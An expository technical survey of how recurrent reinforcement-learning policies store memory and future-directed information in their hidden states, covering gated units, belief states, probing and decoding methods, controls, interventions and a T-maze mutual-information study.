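# Memory and future-directed computation in the hidden states of recurrent neural network policies

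## Recurrent policies and what their hidden state could contain

A recurrent policy is a neural network that chooses an agent's actions and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next. Such networks are common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They are most useful when a single observation leaves out something the agent needs. After training, the weights are fixed, and the hidden state is the only part of the network that can retain information about earlier events in the episode. Some of what it contains must therefore be memory. It is much less clear whether it also contains information about the future, such as food the agent has yet to reach or the agent's own later moves.

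### Acting on what is out of view

An environment is partially observable when a single observation does not reveal its full state. For example, a walker sees berries on a bush to the left of the path, then goes behind a boulder that hides the bush. The view from there is the same whether or not the bush had berries, but the best next step is different. A policy without memory maps each observation straight to an action, so it has to treat the two cases alike. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, call such a policy suboptimal in general for this reason.

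A recurrent policy works in a loop. At step $t$ the network receives an observation $o_t$, combines it with the hidden state left over from the previous step, and computes a new hidden state, from which it selects an action $a_t$. The action changes the environment, the environment supplies the next observation, and the loop starts again:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

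The second expression means that the agent draws its action from a probability distribution $\pi$ that depends on $h_t$. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the policy depends on the current observation as well as the hidden state. Other designs also feed in the previous action, which helps a walker who can no longer see the bush work out the bush's direction from the steps taken since losing sight of it.

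The weights fix the function $f$, so it is the same at every step and in every episode. The weights can therefore hold general facts (berries grow on sunny slopes), but only the hidden state can hold the fact that this particular bush had berries this morning.

### How a gate sets the length of memory

The oldest recurrent networks compute every unit's value afresh at each step, which makes it hard to train them to keep anything for long. Gated networks add a mechanism for leaving a value alone. A widely used one is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), for which Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give the update

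$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = \tanh\big(W o_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ is the proposed new content of the hidden state. The update gate $z_t$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, which sets how much of the old value the candidate replaces. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much the old state contributes to the candidate. The network computes both gates from the current observation and the previous hidden state.

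The update gate $z$ sets how long a unit remembers. If $z = 0.01$ and the candidate contributes nothing, the unit keeps 99% of its value per step, so a fraction $0.99^k$ remains after $k$ steps, and half remains after $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$ steps. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, interpret $1/z$ as the unit's forgetting time, which is 100 steps here. They therefore initialize the gate bias to $-\log(T-1)$, which gives a unit a memory of about $T$ steps before any training. In their experiments, networks initialized this way did far better than networks with standard initialization at copying a sequence after a delay of 500 or 2,000 steps.

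The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is older than the GRU and keeps its content in a separate memory cell, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$. Its forget gate $f_t$ and input gate $i_t$ can vary independently, whereas the GRU uses a single gate to control both keeping and writing. An output gate determines how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. A state-space model uses a linear update, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B o_t$, and in newer variants $A$ and $B$ change with the input. The same decay rule applies to all these designs. *Naju* (2026), which presents a state-space model, gives an example in which a retention of 0.999 per step leaves 36.8% of a stored contribution after 1,000 steps and 13.5% after 2,000, so the memory fades gradually with no fixed cutoff.

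These figures describe an isolated unit, and units in a working network behave differently. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020) derives the decay for an LSTM by setting the input to zero and ignoring the connections between units. With those connections, a group of units can sustain a value for longer than any one gate would suggest. Gates also respond to the input, so a unit may hold its value almost perfectly through an uneventful stretch and overwrite it when a new bush comes into view. Halving a value's magnitude also does not halve the information it carries, since later weights can amplify a faint value as long as other activity does not obscure it.

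### The belief state

What would an ideal memory contain? The standard answer is the belief state, the probability distribution over the environment's true state given everything observed and done so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out how to update it by Bayes' rule. For an environment with separate, countable states the update is

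$$b_t(s') \propto O(o_t \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

where $T$ gives the probability that an action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ gives the probability of an observation in a given state. The sum carries the old belief forward through the expected changes in the environment, and the factor $O$ corrects it with the new observation.

Suppose birds strip the bush with a probability of 5% per step. Ten steps after the walker loses sight of the bush, the probability that the berries are still there is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. The walker then glimpses the bush through a gap and sees no berries. If the berries were still there, such a glimpse would show them four times out of five. The new probability is therefore $0.60 \times 0.2$ divided by $0.60 \times 0.2 + 0.40$, or about 0.23. The only information from the past that this calculation used was the earlier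 probability, 0.60.

That is also why the belief suffices for optimal action. In these models the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action, so the past helps predict the future only through the probabilities of the present state. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same expected reward for any course of action. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) uses this to treat a partially observable problem as a fully observable one whose states are beliefs.

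The hidden state is updated like a belief, with each step computing a new one from the old one and the latest observation. This doesn't imply that a good recurrent policy must contain the whole belief. *Informed POMDP* (2023) defines a summary of the history as sufficient if some policy that uses only the summary can achieve as much reward as the best policy that uses the whole history. The hidden state of any optimal recurrent policy meets this definition, which allows it to omit information that doesn't affect reward. Lambrechts and colleagues found that the hidden state held less information about task-irrelevant variables as training progressed. Computing an exact belief would also require $T$ and $O$. An agent under model-free training starts with neither, and it receives no simulator of its environment and no training to build one.

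### Value, discounting and the horizon

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate a value function, the expected sum of discounted future rewards from a given situation:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This sum is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still matter. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with $\gamma = 0.97$ on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its effective horizon is about 33 steps, and episodes can last almost 120 steps. A reward 33 steps away still has 37% of its weight, and one 100 steps away has less than 5%.

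The same arithmetic that describes the fading memory also applies to the future, but the horizon and the memory length are separate. For example, an observation from 500 steps ago may determine whether the agent gets food on the next step.

### Stored memory and used memory

Information is stored in $h_t$ if an observer can recover it from there, and the policy uses it if changing it would change what the agent does. The hidden state can easily store information that the policy doesn't use, because the update equation mixes in every observation, whether or not it matters to the task. An LSTM can keep a value in its memory cell while the output gate blocks it from the rest of the network. A GRU exposes its whole state, but the action may still not depend on some patterns in it.

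After training a nine-layer version of their agent, Bush and colleagues used probes, simple models that predict a variable from the agent's activations, to recover its planned box pushes. The probes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but altering the activations steered the boxes far more successfully at layer 6. The researchers guess that several layers represent the plan but only layer 6 changes it.

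A test can also miss a memory that the walker will use later. If erasing the memory of the bush leaves the next action unchanged, the walker may not be hungry yet, so the test has to run long enough for the memory to affect its actions.

### Four grades of future-directed content

The question about the future arose because model-free agents began to behave as if they planned. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban without a model of the game. It solved 99% of the test levels drawn from the same set as its training levels. It also solved considerably more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect of a planner.

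Behaviour of this kind suggests planning, but animal research gives reason for caution. Some birds store food in ways that seem to anticipate future hunger, but according to *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, model-free learning is enough to explain how they adapt. *What can associative learning do for planning?* argues that learned values can produce behaviour that meets a published definition of flexible planning, even in models that cannot simulate outcomes. Part of the dispute is over what "planning" means. Guez and colleagues measured planning by its effect, foresight, and questioned whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should be excluded from counting as one. A question about hidden states, however, has to be judged by mechanism, and the possible mechanisms range from weak to strong.

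The weakest kind of future-directed content is correlation with later events. A hidden state that records an agent's position and heading will predict its position five steps later, because position changes gradually. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) notes that a recurrent summary which predicts later observations as well as possible is also a sufficient summary of the environment's hidden variables. Future decoding means predicting from $h_t$ something that happens $k$ steps later, and it can therefore succeed on a network that only remembers. Researchers compare its accuracy with a present-state baseline, the accuracy they reach from the true current situation alone. Memory can still explain a result that beats this baseline. For example, whether a walker has seen berries is not part of the landscape, but it helps predict whether the walker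 will turn back, so a memory of having seen them would be enough.

Value is the next grade. It is about the future by definition, and it is still not a plan, because it is one number with no moves in it. If the berries are worth 1 and lie ten steps away, then with $\gamma = 0.97$ the value is about 0.74, and two different ten-step routes to them give the same 0.74. Nor does the agent have to consider either route to arrive at the number. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe the usual model-free rule, which after each move from $s$ to $s'$ nudges the stored estimate:

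$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

with $\alpha$ as the size of the nudge. Over many visits the worth of the food spreads back along the path, and at the moment of choice the agent only looks the result up. Such an estimate shows its limits when something changes. If a passage closes, an agent that relies on stored values first has to travel through the changed part of the maze, while one that computes values from a model can reroute at once. Many recurrent policies also output a value estimate during training from the same hidden state that drives their actions, so finding value there is close to guaranteed.

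Russek and colleagues also study the successor representation, which falls between a value and a plan. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place in the future, with later visits discounted. An agent that has it can adjust immediately when the reward moves but, if the representation is in its basic form, not when a passage closes. A probe could decode future places from it, even though it contains no sequence of moves or single route.

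A plan representation is information in the hidden state about specific later moves, beyond the present-state baseline, that changes behaviour when altered. The definition requires an intervention, a direct change to the hidden state, because decoding alone may not show that the network has computed those moves. When the environment and policy are both deterministic, the environment's state and $h_t$ together determine the entire future, so a powerful enough decoder could compute every later move itself. The best evidence that the network has computed them is that rewriting the decoded moves in the hidden state makes the agent carry out the rewritten ones.

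Search, the strongest grade, is computation that generates possible courses of action, evaluates them and chooses among them. Bush and colleagues require something close to this for any planning, since they say an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. A network can represent a plan without search, since it might recall a familiar route and follow it without considering alternatives. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a plan in the hidden state that drives behaviour, but a probe for the value of each plan failed, and the paper lists the absence of explicit search as a low-confidence finding.

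## How hidden states are decoded and what a decoder proves

Researchers usually use probes, also called decoders, to find out what a hidden state contains. Most probes are linear, so they can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. If a linear probe correctly predicts the agent's position on new data, the hidden state contains the position in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Supporting a claim about memory or planning takes several more steps.

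### Fitting a decoder for each time offset

Researchers let the trained agent act with its weights fixed, and at every step they save $h_t$ along with the variables they care about, such as the agent's coordinates or whether a predator is nearby. They then pair each hidden state with the value $y_{t+k}$ that the variable takes $k$ steps later. A negative $k$ pairs it with an earlier value. For a quantity such as position, ridge regression finds the weights $A$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

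$$\sum_t \lVert y_{t+k} - A h_t - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2$$

The sum is the squared prediction error, and the last term penalizes large weights, with $\alpha$ setting how heavily. If the rows of a matrix $H$ are the hidden states and the rows of $Y$ are the matching targets, both with their averages subtracted, the solution is

$$A^\top = (H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1} H^\top Y$$

Without the penalty, the inverse may not exist, because some hidden units duplicate others or never become active. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) uses ridge regression for a foraging agent with 512 hidden units, partly because some units stayed inactive for entire episodes. With a single unit, the penalty multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight by $S/(S+\alpha)$, where $S$ is the sum of the unit's squared activations. A very active unit therefore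 keeps nearly all its weight, while the weight of a nearly inactive unit shrinks almost to zero.

Researchers fit a separate decoder, with its own weights, for each offset $k$ and plot accuracy against $k$. A good score at $k = 50$ doesn't imply that the hidden state has a separate entry for that moment, since the decoder may be using the units that carry the present position.

For a yes-or-no variable, the linear model is logistic regression. It turns a weighted sum into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h_t + b)})$. With more than two classes, each class gets its own weight vector $w$.

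### Three measures of accuracy

The usual score for a quantity is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. Perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. On new data the score can be negative, because a bad decoder can do worse than the average. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) expresses the error in the variable's own units, and equals the standard deviation of the variable times $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. If an agent's position has a standard deviation of 20 squares, an $R^2$ of 0.75 corresponds to an RMSE of 10 squares.

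Either measure can mislead when researchers compare agents. The same 10-square error gives an $R^2$ of only 0.17 for an agent that stays closer to home and whose position has a standard deviation of 11 squares. An agent that hardly moves will have a small RMSE even if its hidden state contains no information about position.

Accuracy is a poor score for rare events. If a predator is in view on 2% of steps, a decoder that always outputs "no predator" is right 98% of the time. The ROC curve avoids this problem by plotting, for every threshold, the share of predator steps the decoder detects against the share of other steps it wrongly flags. The area under the curve, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen predator step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen step without one, so random guessing gives 0.5 however rare predators are.

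A decoder with a high ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms when the positive class is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are predator steps, and a decoder detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 84% of its alarms are wrong. Bush and colleagues had a similar imbalance in Sokoban, where the agent never pushes a box off most squares. They used the macro F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses for each class and weights all classes equally.

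### Why the test data must come from a different stretch of time

If time steps are assigned to the training and test sets at random, as is usual in machine learning, a decoder can score well by fitting coincidences specific to one walk. The hidden state and the agent's position at step 500 are almost the same as at steps 499 and 501, so a random split places near-copies of most test steps in the training set.

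Because neighbouring positions are correlated, the data contain fewer independent observations than steps. If the correlation is 0.99, 10,000 steps estimate the average position only as precisely as $10{,}000 \times 0.01/1.99 \approx 50$ independent observations would. A decoder with 512 weights per coordinate can easily overfit such a sample.

The remedy is to split the data into long blocks of time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained each decoder on the first 75% of an episode and tested it on the last 25%. Leeftink and colleagues held out whole trajectories, 20% of the total, and Bush and colleagues tested on separate puzzle levels. Holding out whole episodes is stricter when each episode has a new layout, because a split within an episode puts the same food patches and obstacles in both the training and test data.

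When researchers split a single episode into training and test blocks, they should also leave a gap between the blocks. At $k = 100$, the last 100 hidden states in the training block have targets in the test block, so researchers should drop those states. Splitting within an episode can also understate what the hidden state contains. If the agent explores early and returns to known food later, a decoder trained on the early steps may fail on the later ones even though the hidden state still contains the information.

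### Predicting the future from the present position alone

A decoder can pass a proper held-out test and still have nothing to do with memory or plans. Take an agent that moves along a line according to

$$x_{t+1} = 0.99\, x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. At each step the agent drifts 1% of the way back towards the centre and receives a random push. Suppose its hidden state contains the current position $x_t$ and nothing else. Applying the rule $k$ times gives

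$$x_{t+k} = 0.99^k\, x_t + \text{(noise from the } k \text{ steps in between)}$$

Let $\sigma^2$ be the long-run variance of the position. The part that $x_t$ predicts has variance $0.99^{2k}\sigma^2$ and the noise accounts for the rest, so the best possible decoder reaches

$$R^2 = 0.99^{2k}$$

The decoder's score for the position $k$ steps ahead is about 0.37 at $k = 50$ and 0.13 at $k = 100$. The scores for past positions are identical, because the correlation between two positions $k$ steps apart is $0.99^k$ in either direction. Someone who compared this decoder only with guessing the average would report that the hidden state encodes position up to 100 steps into the past and the future. But the hidden state holds no record of where the agent has been, and there is no plan for it to hold, because the pushes are random. Slow movement alone produces a curve that peaks at the present and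 falls off evenly on both sides.

The shape of the curve also depends on the target. If the decoder predicts the displacement $x_{t+k} - x_t$ instead of the position, the same algebra gives $R^2 = (1 - 0.99^k)/2$. This score rises with $k$, from 0.20 at $k = 50$ to 0.32 at $k = 100$, because an agent far from the centre will probably be nearer to it later. Two studies of the same agent could therefore report opposite trends if one decoded position and the other displacement.

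### Controls and the errors they catch

The simplest control is a decoder that receives only the current observation. It identifies cases where that observation is enough to predict the answer, such as when a predator now on screen is next to the agent three steps later. If a decoder that reads the hidden state outperforms this control, that is evidence of memory, because the hidden state must have kept information from earlier observations. It doesn't show that the network computes anything about the future, because an agent that cannot see its own coordinates may work out its position by keeping track of its steps, and a decoder can then use that position to predict later ones.

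To catch that error, researchers need a present-state baseline, which is a decoder fit to the true state copied from the simulator. Leeftink and colleagues used this baseline as an upper limit on what perfect tracking of the state could achieve, whereas Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared their decoders with the agent's average displacement. The baseline is demanding because the true state includes things the agent has had no chance to observe. Even if a decoder does worse with the hidden state than with the true state, the hidden state may still contain information that the true state lacks.

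Another control replaces the trained network with an untrained one of the same design. A recurrent network with random weights still retains some information about recent inputs. In a GRU whose gates sit near 0.5, an observation from five steps back still has about 3% of its original weight, and a probe can amplify it. For a fair comparison, the untrained network should receive the same observations as the trained agent, because its own actions would lead to different ones.

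*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the whole field should use this control. Its title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to predict emotion. The paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights. A simple probe used the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to predict whether the sentiment was positive, with better than trivial accuracy. The paper reports that comparing results with those from randomized networks removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects substantially smaller.

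Researchers can test the analysis itself by training a decoder on hidden states paired with the wrong labels. If the decoder still beats chance on held-out data, information is leaking from the training set to the test set. It is better to pair the hidden states of one episode with the labels of another than to shuffle individual steps, which destroys the smoothness of the labels over time and makes the control too easy to beat.

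Shuffling can also expose a decoder that only recovers elapsed time. If an agent tends to be hungry late in an episode, elapsed time alone predicts hunger quite well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models. Its probes predict whether copying a given hidden state into another run will succeed, and states from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states from the same position in the chain. All 50 probes at the layers it focuses on beat that control, by a mean of 0.284 in ROC-AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. The equivalent for an agent would be shuffling hunger labels among episodes at the same time step.

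### When the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, using the hidden state only to tell situations apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary the same random label everywhere it occurred. No rule connects the words to these labels, so a probe can only memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

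A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network could therefore have memorized most of its answers, even though it matched the linear probe on parts of speech. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech. For an agent in a grid, a similar test would assign each square a random colour and train the probe to predict the colour of the current square. A probe that can do this could also memorize what the agent usually does from each square.

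Hewitt and Liang also ran their probes on an untrained recurrent network, and the results show why one control is rarely enough. The linear probe was about as accurate on the untrained network (96.3%) as on the second layer of ELMo (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. Accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. From the difference in selectivity, Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the trained layer depend much less on recognizing individual words.

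*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task's random labels. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on them, which would make it the least selective method in the paper, although other tests there suggested the opposite. The same thing could happen with a spatial task. If a hidden state had one unit for each square, even a linear probe would learn the random colours perfectly, because the hidden state already separates the squares. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show whether the probe or the hidden state is responsible, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it the same way. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose counting the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so that the probe's complexity adds to the total.

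These controls don't help with the agent on the line. A linear decoder of its position 50 steps ahead would be highly selective and would beat both shuffled labels and an untrained network that had not retained the position. Only a comparison with the true present state would show that the future position can be predicted from the present state alone.

### Measuring what the hidden state adds

Fitting one decoder to the hidden state and another to the present state, then subtracting the second score from the first, can hide what the hidden state adds. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows why. Suppose the agent's position 50 steps from now depends partly on its present position and partly on which of several food patches it saw earlier, and that these two are unrelated. Suppose also that the present position explains 37% of the variance in the future position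 and the remembered patch explains 20%, leaving 43% unexplained. If the hidden state contains only the patch, the subtraction gives $0.20 - 0.37 = -0.17$, even though the hidden state contains information about the future position that the present position lacks.

The better test gives the present state to both decoders and adds the hidden state to only one of them:

$$\text{gain}_k = R^2_k(\text{present state and } h_t) - R^2_k(\text{present state})$$

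In the example, the gain is $0.57 - 0.37 = 0.20$, which is the correct answer and about a third of the 0.63 that the present position left unexplained. For the agent on the line, the gain is zero at every $k$. Once $x_t$ is known, the remaining uncertainty about future positions comes from noise that has not yet occurred, and the hidden state holds no further information about past positions.

When Hewitt and colleagues subtracted separate scores in the language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers. The conditional test showed that only the information available from the word alone was fading, while the information that came from context persisted into deeper layers.

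For an agent, the present state should include at least position, heading and the current observation. Heading matters because an agent moving left tends to keep moving left, and the observation matters because a wall or predator in view will affect the next moves. Researchers also have to measure the gain from adding the hidden state on held-out data, because adding 512 activations to a regression nearly always improves the fit to the training data, even when the activations are noise.

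A positive gain can still be spurious if the baseline decoder is too simple. For example, an agent might circle the arena, going up along the left wall and down along the right, so that its next position is a nonlinear function of its present one. A hidden state that contains some nonlinear function of the present position would then improve a linear decoder's predictions, even if it held no memory or plan. Giving the baseline a separate input for each grid square, or using a nonlinear decoder, removes this advantage.

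Adding past observations to the baseline can help distinguish memory from further computation. However, the hidden state is itself computed from the history of observations (and actions, in designs that feed those in). A sufficiently powerful decoder with the full history could therefore reproduce anything in the hidden state, and the gain would vanish. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, which in the mathematical sense carries as much information about its topic as the readable version but is far less useful. Probing measures the information that a given kind of decoder can use. If the hidden state improved prediction of later moves over the full history, that would mean the network had already done some of the computation needed to predict them. Testing whether the agent acts on the result requires an intervention.

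### Changing the hidden state

The most direct intervention adds a probe's weight vector to the hidden state:

$$h_t' = h_t + \beta w$$

If $w$ is the probe's vector for the class "will turn left", adding it to the hidden state always raises the probe's score for a left turn, but the agent may not turn left. If it does, $w$ can cause left turns, though this doesn't show that the network normally causes them this way. A large push in any direction may also disturb behaviour, so Bush and colleagues compared their interventions in Sokoban with random vectors of similar length. Researchers also need to predict a specific change in behaviour, because an agent that freezes or spins is no evidence that they rewrote a plan.

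Another method replaces part of one hidden state with the corresponding part of another. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions of interest, the new state is

$$\hat{h} = h^{\text{target}} + P\,(h^{\text{source}} - h^{\text{target}})$$

Two walkers are behind the boulder from the previous section. One saw berries on the bush, and the other saw it bare. Their views are now identical, so exchanging their entire hidden states must exchange their behaviour for as long as the views stay the same, because nothing else inside the two networks differs. We therefore learn little from a full exchange. Exchanging only a few directions can show that the memory of the berries lies in those directions and that other content, such as the route home, does not.

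Ablation removes a direction from the hidden state $h$, usually by projecting it out, $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\hat{w}$, where $\hat{w}$ is the unit vector along that direction. Researchers often take a large drop in performance as proof that the network needs the information, and no drop as proof that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether the information remained after ablation in small sequence models, including recurrent ones, that had to track a running quantity such as the depth of nested brackets. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In one network, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988.

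If two units both contain the same value $y$, the hidden state is $(y, y)$. When a probe reads $y$ from the first unit and the researcher erases that unit, the state becomes $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. The network's performance collapses if later computation uses the first unit and is unaffected if it uses the second, but the hidden state still contains $y$ in both cases.

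Jiang instead removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, and compares the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms, against less than 3% for random directions. Removing a single direction had lowered one of the models' accuracy on one task by only 0.02%. The method erases only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear copy of the information could survive.

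Ablation has a further weakness when used to test for plans. If a hidden state predicts future position largely through present position, it will use many of the same directions for both. Erasing the future position then erases the present one too, and an agent without its present position will perform badly whether or not it had a plan. Ablation can also miss information that the network does use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that behaviour can stay unchanged because a redundant pathway takes over, and a recurrent network may also recompute the erased value from the next observation.

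### States the network never visits

All these methods rely on the network being able to reach the altered hidden state by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this often fails. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of a state on its right edge, $(r, 0)$, with the second coordinate of a state at its top, $(0, r)$, gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, $\sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41r$ from the centre. The same problem arises for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. In an agent, hunger and the time since the last meal rise together, so replacing only one of them may produce a hidden state that represents extreme hunger immediately after a meal.

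Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in trained networks and found that three common kinds of intervention all moved the activations further from their natural distribution than one natural sample lies from another. Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$ and the shift $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, the layer's output does not change.

Other shifts activate pathways that are inactive in normal operation, and the result can seem to confirm a researcher's hypothesis. For example, two units might always agree in natural runs, while a third responds only when they disagree and makes the agent turn left. A researcher who changes one of the pair sees a left turn and concludes that this unit encodes turning left, but the turn came from the third unit, which never responds in natural runs. Grant and colleagues also describe changes that leave behaviour normal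 in the test and disrupt it only in other circumstances.

Researchers can at least check how unusual an altered state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting models that score text, computes the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(h' - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h' - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. It flags altered activations with $D$ above 2 by default, and treats them as suspect if they also have a sizeable effect on the output. The threshold has to suit the size of the network. With 512 units, natural states themselves typically lie about $\sqrt{512} \approx 23$ from the mean on this measure.

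In a recurrent policy, one check is not enough, because the altered state feeds into the next update and affects every later state. If the dynamics pull nearby states back towards ones the agent normally visits, the disturbance fades within a few steps, and any later change in behaviour is easier to trust. Otherwise, the agent may spend the rest of the episode in states it has never visited.

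## Belief and value gradients in small control tasks

In a small enough task, researchers can calculate what an ideal memory would contain at every step and compare the hidden state with it. They first compared the hidden state with the belief state, and more recently with the gradient of the value function, which gives the change in value for a small change in the agent's situation.

### A maze that requires one bit of memory

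In 2022, Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with one arm going up and one going down. A treasure lies in one of the arms. The agent starts at the far end of the corridor, where its first observation, "up" or "down", gives the location of the treasure. It then observes "corridor" on every square until the junction, where it observes "junction". The agent receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and -0.1 for entering the wrong arm or bumping into a wall. Entering either arm ends the episode.

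In a corridor of length 50, the agent has to retain its first observation for 50 moves. The junction looks the same wherever the treasure is, so a policy without memory can only guess which arm to take. If a network almost always picks the correct arm, it must have stored the first observation and used it. Researchers can establish this from its behaviour alone, without altering the hidden state.

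The agent needs only this one bit to act well, because the best move in the corridor is always to the right. But the researchers trained the networks to estimate a Q-function, the expected discounted reward after each possible action, given the history so far. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. With a discount factor of 0.98, the best action has a value of 4 at the junction and $4 \times 0.98^{50} \approx 1.46$ at the start. Accurate estimates therefore depend on the agent's position, which it can only work out by keeping track of its moves. This training encourages the network to store information about position as well as the bit.

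The study compared five recurrent cells, each with two layers of 32 hidden units. They were the LSTM, the GRU, the minimal gated unit (MGU, a simplified relative of the GRU), and two versions of the bistable recurrent cell (BRC and nBRC), whose units can settle at either of two stable values.

### Measuring information about the belief

When every move succeeds, the belief puts all its probability on the true state, which is the treasure's location and the agent's position. With 51 positions and two possible treasure locations, there are 102 states. The researchers also tested a version in which the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3, so counting moves no longer gives its exact position.

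To compare hidden states with beliefs, they estimated the mutual information between the two, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They trained a separate neural network to give a score $T$ to each pair of a hidden state and a belief. Some pairs came from the same moment, and others were shuffled. The training maximized the right-hand side of

$$I(h; b) \geq \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}[e^{T}]$$

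If the network gives every pair the same score, the right-hand side is zero. If the hidden state identifies all 102 states perfectly and the agent visits them equally often, the network can give a score of $\log 102$ to matching pairs and a very low score to mismatched ones. A shuffled pair matches by chance one time in 102, so the average of $e^T$ over shuffled pairs is about $102 \times 1/102 = 1$, and its logarithm is zero. The bound is then $\log 102$, or 6.67 bits. The best networks reached an estimated 6.5 bits. In a corridor of length 100, where the maximum is 7.66 bits, they reached about 7.0.

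The scoring network is nonlinear, so it can find information that a linear probe would miss. The policy may not be able to use all of it.

Mutual information and return (the discounted reward per episode) both rose during training. Across all cells, the correlation between them was 0.82 in the corridor of length 50, 0.53 in the longer corridor and 0.55 in the version with random moves. In the two corridors without random moves, no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information achieved the maximum return. The LSTM had trouble reaching a high return and also had lower mutual information than the other cells.

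These correlations include measurements from throughout training, and both quantities tend to increase as a network trains, so they would be somewhat correlated even if neither affected the other. The total number of bits also doesn't show which part of the belief the network has kept. A network that tracked its position perfectly but lost the treasure's location would hold $\log_2 51 \approx 5.67$ bits, which is above the 5-bit threshold, but the agent would still have to guess at the junction. The evidence that the networks remember the location comes from their return.

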